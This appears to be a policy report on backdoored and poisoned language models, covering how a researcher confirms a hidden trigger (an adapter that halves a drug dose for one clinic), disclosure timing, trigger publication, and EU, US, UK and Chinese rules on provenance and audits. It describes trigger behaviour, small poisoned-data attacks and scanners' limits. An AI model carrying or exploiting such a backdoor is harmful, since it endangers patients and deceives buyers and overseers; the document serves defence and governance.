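Suppose instead that a researcher downloads the adapter and notices that it halves the dose of one drug whenever a letter comes from a particular clinic. The researcher should first rule out a local fault by downloading a new copy and checking its hash. The next step would be to run the adapter on 100 letters with the clinic's name and the same 100 with another clinic's name, then repeat both runs on the base model alone. If the dose is wrong in 90 letters in the first run and almost never in the other three, the adapter is very likely responsible.

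The researcher should then save the weights, tokenizer, prompt template, settings and outputs needed to repeat the test, because the original files may soon disappear. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. GitHub disabled the project's repository soon after the news came out, which hindered people who were still investigating. The saved copy should stay offline, because uploading it would spread the backdoor.

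Researchers who find a software flaw normally report it privately to the developer and allow time for a fix. With a backdoor, the developer or one of its employees may have planted it. The researcher should therefore notify the developer and the company that hosts the model at the same time, and perhaps also a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The report should describe what the model does without guessing who is responsible, since the developer may be a victim too.

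Longpre and colleagues propose a more formal system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), with a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules for the people who look for them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect those who report them in good faith. A shared organisation would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw. This is especially important for backdoors, because a backdoor in a popular base model can reach hundreds of companies that have never dealt with each other. A form for backdoors should also include the file hash, the activation rate, the false trigger rate and the results from a clean model.

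The model host Hugging Face lets users report a repository and can take down its page, but it can't remove copies people have downloaded. Its model pages list fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions of a model, but the list depends on uploaders naming the model they started from.

Signed records can fill some of the gaps in that list, and so can the methods owners use to detect stolen copies of their models. Yang and colleagues tested their black-box method on fine-tuned, merged and compressed models, the versions a researcher would need to trace. If the weights are public, comparing them directly works better. In the same tests, white-box methods identified about 90% of the models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, while the black-box method identified 54%. The researcher still has to try the trigger on each model, because the backdoor may not have survived the changes.

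Public registries are less suited to backdoored models. The XZ backdoor received a number in CVE, the main international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so a deliberate backdoor can qualify. But a CVE record identifies products by name and version, while a backdoored model can spread under hundreds of new names. An entry for a model would need to include file hashes and list the known derived models. The smaller AI Vulnerability Database also accepts reports about models.

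When the host withdraws the adapter, it should leave a notice with the adapter's name and hash so users can tell whether they have it. The notice should advise them to go back to a version that predates the backdoor or to stop using the model. Any version the developer offers as repaired needs its own audit.

### When to publish the trigger

Publishing the trigger lets users test their own copies and search their logs, but it also lets anyone set off the backdoor in a model that is still running. People will exploit a published trigger even when all it does is make a model stop, as they have with Anthropic's string.

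The right choice depends on who could set off the payload before publication. In the dose example, any letter from the clinic could do it, so patients are already at risk and the researcher should warn hospitals immediately and name both the clinic and the drug. If a secret password makes a coding agent run an attacker's commands, the attacker may still be the only one who knows it. The researcher should then publish the model's name and hash first, and give the password privately to companies that need to search their logs. The password can become public once the main hosts have withdrawn the model and known users have had a chance to respond. If the trigger turns out to be a harmless ownership mark, publishing it would make the mark useless without protecting anyone.

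Researchers who find a software flaw often allow 90 days for a fix before they publish. That is probably too long for an open-weight model, since nobody can send a fix to the downloaded copies and the delay mostly lets more people download the model.

Publishing a hash of the trigger would let users check their logs for it without learning the phrase, but this is safe only if the trigger is long and unpredictable. A computer that tries ten billion hashes a second would get through all 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases in about 28 hours. Adding a secret random number to the hash would prevent this, but users could then no longer check their logs.

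### Protection for people who report

A company's terms of use may forbid the tests that expose a backdoor, and the company can suspend a researcher's account or threaten to sue. Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise a safe harbour, meaning they would take no such action against people who follow published rules in good faith. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing.

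Someone who tests a downloaded model on their own computer needs no account and is less exposed, although the model's licence may restrict them. They should never try the trigger on another organisation's live system. Doing so on the hospital's system could put a wrong dose into a real patient's notes.

Companies also need protection if they are to warn each other. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an information-sharing centre for AI. Its members would be the leading AI developers, the large data-centre operators and security agencies such as the NSA and the FBI. Companies would report incidents and new attack methods, and the agencies would share what they know about the attackers and any ongoing operations. Sharing would be voluntary, unlike the incident reports that some laws require.

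The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan already calls for a centre with the same name, but Banerjee and Aarne object that it covers the industries that use AI and not the companies that develop it. They also want an explicit safe harbour in competition law for sharing information about data poisoning, because the existing exemptions for ordinary cyberattacks may not cover it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has its own sharing agreement, but it lacks government involvement and this legal protection.

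The proposed membership makes sense for attacks by foreign states on the most advanced models, but it suits a poisoned adapter poorly because it leaves out Hugging Face, independent researchers and the small companies that make adapters. A hospital that discovered the halved dose would not be a member of the centre either, and other hospitals would hear about it only if a member chose to pass on the warning.

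## What laws, standards and buyers require

The hospital has had to negotiate with its supplier for the training data, a role in choosing the random numbers and a list of planted behaviours, because the law would guarantee it little of this. As of December 2026, many developers must describe their training data or report serious incidents, but none of the main rules explicitly requires anyone to search a finished model for a backdoor.

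### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, separately from general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, requires measures against poisoning attacks on the training data and on "pre-trained components used in training" (European Commission, *Article 15*). This duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A provider that builds on an open-weight model is therefore responsible for guarding against backdoors in that model.

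However, a provider needs these measures only "where appropriate", and Article 15 specifies no test or minimum detection rate. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which does not clearly cover a backdoor planted by the provider itself. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds shortcomings in these provisions and interprets them as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. A test based on that interpretation could easily miss a well-made backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged.

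Providers of high-risk systems must also keep a technical file. Annex IV requires it to describe any third-party models they used, where the training data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, the security measures, and the test results. National authorities can demand the file. But the provider of a recruitment system assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to read the file before the sale, and the customer gets only instructions for use. The file could help an investigator trace a backdoor, but it would contain nothing about the backdoor itself if the provider never looked for one.

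None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. Its preamble cites late technical standards and a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review puts hiring and credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, and warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

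The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What they record or test | Who may see it | Would it expose a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, except most open ones | The training process, the origin of the data, and how the developer filtered it | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Not directly, but it could help trace one |
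| Public summary of training content | All developers of general-purpose models, including open ones | The main datasets and websites | Everyone | Almost never |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that signed it and make the most powerful models | Model evaluations, security measures, and checks of training data for tampering | The AI Office | Possibly, if the checks are good |

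The Act exempts developers who release a model's weights under a free and open licence from preparing an Annex XI file, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This leaves a large gap below that level, where the models that outsiders modify most may have no file.

The public summary is too coarse to fill this gap. Under the Commission's template, a developer names the top 10% of the websites it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each, though smaller developers can name fewer. If an attacker posts 250 poisoned documents on an obscure site, that site is unlikely to appear on the list. The summary is more useful after someone announces that a well-known public dataset is poisoned, because people can then check which models used it.

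The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a search for planted data. It treats tampered training data as an insider threat, which fits the risk of poisoning in the later stages of training, but it doesn't specify how to check for it. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

### What US evaluators have tested

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to examine foreign AI systems for security weaknesses, including possible backdoors. CAISI has since published several evaluations of Chinese models, but none appears to include a search for hidden triggers.

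The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI found that agents using the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't a backdoor, because the attacker doesn't need to alter the model.

Later evaluations mostly measured ability. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the most advanced models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute on another Chinese model, covered only hacking skills.

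CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) went further into security. CAISI downloaded the model's weights, ran a compressed version on its own servers, and tried 31 publicly known ways to hijack an agent through emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded. It also tested how readily the model helped with hacking and dangerous biology. Since CAISI had the weights, it could also have run a trigger scanner on them. A clean scan would have had the limits described earlier, but it would at least have addressed the question in the Action Plan.

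Another CAISI result shows how much an evaluation depends on knowing which condition to test. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An evaluator who tested only in English would have seen much less of this agreement. CAISI could find the difference because language is an obvious thing to vary, unlike a rare phrase chosen by an attacker.

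A second example looks even more like a backdoor, but it would be wrong to call it one without evidence of intent. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a congressional report citing researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. As with a backdoor, a harmful change in behaviour follows a specific condition, but the change may be an accidental effect of training the models to avoid those topics.

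NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluations when federal agencies buy through USAi, a government AI platform. These evaluations would be a good place to add a backdoor scan, since agencies could make it a condition of purchase.

### US guidance, purchasing terms and state law

Most American guidance on poisoning is voluntary, while the binding rules are mainly about transparency.

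| Rule or guidance | Who has to follow it | What they record or test | Who may see it | Would it expose a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's secure-development practices for generative AI (2024) | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Signs of poisoning in the training data, and where the data came from | Whoever the developer chooses | Possibly |
| AI data security guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners (2025) | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Origin, hashes and signatures of datasets | Whoever the data's owner chooses | It would expose later changes to a dataset, but not poison that was there from the start |
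| White House budget office memo on buying language models (December 2025) | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | A use policy, a model or data card, and a way for users to report bad answers | The agency | Unlikely |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with extra duties if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework, release reports and serious incidents | The public; incident reports go to the state's emergency office | Rarely, and usually only after harm |
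| California's AB 2013 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of generative AI for public use in California, including anyone who substantially modifies it | A summary of the training datasets | Everyone | Almost never |

The purchasing memo is mainly about political neutrality. An agency that followed it would collect useful documents and perhaps notice a general bias, but would have no particular reason to test for triggers. The defence authorisation act for 2026 addresses backdoors more directly, because it directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI contractors that cover data poisoning and tampering.

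SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. It also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. These employee protections may be more useful than the framework if a senior executive plants a secret loyalty in a model, since a colleague may be the only person able to notice.

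AB 2013 also applies to smaller companies. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what a system does, so a reseller that fine-tunes a model may have to publish a summary of the data it used. But the law covers only systems for use by "members of the public", and its definition of that phrase excludes a hospital's medical staff. The supplier of the hospital's adapter might therefore not have to publish anything.

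Congress has considered wider rules, including H.R. 8094, a bipartisan bill that would make developers of the largest models disclose some information about training (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). Companies have asked for a single federal rule to replace differing state rules, and the White House has proposed a framework that would override state laws. A rule limited to the largest developers might simplify their paperwork, but it would leave out most adapters and modified open-weight models.

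### Britain, the G7 and China

Britain's 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is voluntary. Under the code, developers should record where their training data came from, test models before release, and publish hashes of the components they share so that customers can detect a substituted file. Companies that build on someone else's model should repeat the evaluations themselves and justify in writing any decision to use a poorly documented model. ETSI, a European standards body, has turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223, that buyers can cite in contracts.

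A company that followed the British code would probably catch an altered download. Whether it caught a backdoor in the developer's original weights would depend on the tests it chose. The records mostly stay with the companies involved, and no regulator collects them.

Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries have been working since 2025 on a common list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. Their work creates no legal duty, so buyers can see a bill of materials only if the supplier agrees to provide one. A common list would still make it easier for a hospital in Italy and a supplier in Canada to agree on what a complete one includes.

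China has more detailed rules about training data. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Many of these companies have to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, set out how to do the assessment, and a national standard that builds on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, companies keep licences, contracts or collection records for their data, and reject any source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. People then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole dataset, and at least 96% must pass.

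These thresholds are meant for prohibited content and are far too loose to find a backdoor. A sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss the 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, and the permitted failure rate of 4% is about 25,000 times the poisoned share. The regulator can see the assessment, so the records of origin could still help it trace a backdoor that someone had already found. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement this year has been driven by labels on AI-generated content and by new rules for particular industries.

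### When someone has to report an incident

Incident-reporting laws could expose a backdoor that no test had found, but most apply only after something has gone wrong.

| Rule | What has to happen first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for the most powerful models | A serious security breach involving the model, or serious harm | 5 days for a breach, 10 for a death |
| AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | A death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death |
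| SB 53 | One of several kinds of incident, including tampering with the weights that leads to death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | An attacker exploits a flaw in a digital product | 24 hours for a first warning |

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists discover that the adapter halves one dose and correct every note before a patient receives the drug. The supplier is far too small for SB 53 or the safety chapter of the EU code, and nobody was harmed. The Cyber Resilience Act might apply if the adapter counts as a digital product and someone used the trigger on purpose, but the hospital may not be able to tell whether someone put the trigger in a letter deliberately or it appeared there by chance. The discovery could therefore stay between the hospital and its supplier while other customers keep using the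 adapter.

A duty to report any confirmed backdoor, whether or not it has caused harm, would prevent this. The duty would need a reasonable standard of proof, because scanners raise false alarms and a hasty report could ruin an innocent supplier. If the backdoor is in an adapter, a sensible minimum would be a reproducible trigger that works on the model with the adapter but not on the base model alone.

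### Exercises and voluntary frameworks

Banerjee and Aarne would rather improve defences through exercises and standards than through mandatory audits. They want the US government to pay teams to attack AI developers, with the developers' consent. They base this proposal on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a team from the National Security Agency used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. The exercise showed that existing defences were inadequate and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

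Two groups would share the work, because few people are expert in both halves of it. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that hold training data and weights. Private companies that specialise in machine learning would start with some access and try to plant a behaviour. The companies would work on replicas, since an attack on a real training run could ruin a model that cost millions. They would begin with full access and full knowledge of the defences and have less of both in each round, which would show how much protection a developer needs to stop an attack.

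These exercises could test detectors against people paid to beat them, which research papers rarely do. But Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified and only anonymised lessons shared among participating companies, so a hospital would probably never learn which detectors had failed. Banerjee and Aarne are also unsure how to test poisoning during pre-training, because later training may remove the planted behaviour.

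Under the proposal, one or two companies would volunteer in the first year, and two or three more would join in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers with large federal contracts or a critical-infrastructure designation.

Their second proposal is a voluntary NIST framework with three levels of protection. Each level is defined by the attacker it should withstand.

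| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorists and disgruntled employees | 10 skilled people and up to $1 million |
| 2 | Ordinary operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion |

The framework would cover data records, signed model versions, insider threats, and regular checks that the running weights match the approved ones. NIST could write the first level soon, but the two higher levels depend on unfinished research. Banerjee and Aarne propose new government programmes for this research, including one that would continue TrojAI's work on detecting planted behaviour.

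Defining the levels by attacker lets a buyer ask for "Level 1" without understanding every control behind it. The plan's weakness is that it applies only to the most advanced developers. Banerjee and Aarne deliberately leave out smaller ones to spare them the cost, but a hospital or an ordinary company is more likely to buy from a small supplier than to train with a frontier lab.

### Should records of origin be compulsory?

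Suppose a logistics company in Europe buys a model that ranks job applications. The reseller downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on 30,000 past applications, and sells it under a new name. The model has a backdoor that puts any application mentioning a particular training course at the top of the list.

Under current rules, the company might learn nothing about the model's origin. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model as its developer only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original computation. For a base model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on 30,000 applications might take 10¹⁸, less than 1/200,000 of the threshold. The base model's developer may be exempt because the model is open. The high-risk duties will cover a recruitment system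 from December 2027, but even then the company will have no automatic right to see the technical file.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns, in a joint report with the House's China committee, that someone can adapt a model, rename it and put it in other products without disclosing its origin. Bot Mutiny gives the report's example of Composer 2, which Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Nobody has suggested that Composer 2 has a backdoor, but if someone had found one in Moonshot's model, Cursor's customers would not have known to check Composer 2 for it.

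*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommend an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. Neither recommendation is legally binding. The case for making them compulsory is that small buyers have little bargaining power and may not know what to ask. If every reseller had to supply the same short record, buyers could compare suppliers and act quickly on a warning. Speed matters because models can be hard to replace, and DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

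For the logistics company, the value of a compulsory record depends on where the backdoor entered.

| Source of the backdoor | What the record would do |
|---|---|
| A stranger altered the base weights before the reseller downloaded them | The hash wouldn't match the developer's, so the company could catch it in minutes |
| The base model's own training data | Nothing at first. If someone later found the backdoor, the company would know it was affected |
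| The reseller's 30,000 applications | An auditor would know which data to examine, but would still have to recognise the pattern |
| The reseller planted it on purpose | Very little, although a false statement would help the company in court |

The first objection is cost. If the reseller has ten customers who pay €5,000 each, its revenue is €50,000. Listing the base model, the datasets and their hashes might take two days and cost €1,000, or 2% of that revenue, while an independent audit at €20,000 would cost 40%. A large developer could easily afford both. This reseller could afford to keep the record, but a compulsory audit might put it out of business and leave buyers with fewer suppliers. The EU has already admitted that its rules cost more than it expected, and the Omnibus extends some of the relief for small companies to medium-sized ones.

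Open developers are a harder case because many people who upload modified models are unpaid. A legal duty on them would be difficult to enforce and might drive them away. It makes more sense to put the duty on whoever sells the model. If the reseller can't find out where a free model came from, it can say so, and the buyer can decide whether to accept that.

Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding training data than for withholding its origin. When xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, it argued that the law would force it to reveal valuable information about its datasets. The logistics company's reseller also may not be allowed to share the personal details in job applications. But it could share hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the applications, and an independent auditor could read the applications themselves under a confidentiality agreement. A reseller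 has a weaker case for keeping the base model's name secret, and its main reason for doing so may be that the customer could download the same model for free.

The most serious objection to compulsory records is that a model with perfect paperwork could still be unsafe. The malicious Red Hat packages had valid records, and only the first kind of backdoor in the table above would be found without further work. A compulsory record could even do harm if the company mistook it for a safety certificate and skipped its own tests.

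The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, with what Bot Mutiny calls a narrow waiver process. A provenance record would help enforce such a ban, but a model's nationality is a poor guide to whether someone has tampered with it. An American reseller could add a backdoor to a clean model from either country. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that the US should neither ban Chinese models nor ignore their risks. Applying that approach to backdoors would require tests that CAISI has not yet published.

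On balance, a narrow rule seems worthwhile, requiring anyone who sells a modified model to name the base model, give its hash, list the later changes and declare any planted behaviour. This would cost little and fill a gap in current EU law, which requires almost nothing of sellers between the base developer and the buyer. Audits are better reserved for uses where a hidden fault could do serious harm, and regulators should make clear that a complete record doesn't mean a model is free of backdoors.

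Until there is such a rule, the logistics company has to rely on its contract. It could ask for something like this:

> The Supplier made this model from the base model whose name and hash are in the annex. The annex also lists every dataset and adapter the Supplier has added, every other change it has made, and every hidden behaviour it has planted. The Supplier will keep the training data for three years and let an independent auditor examine it in confidence. We may scan and test the model in any way we choose. If either of us finds a backdoor that the other can reproduce, the Supplier will tell its other customers within three days, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. If the annex is false or incomplete, we may return the model for a full refund and recover the cost of replacing it.
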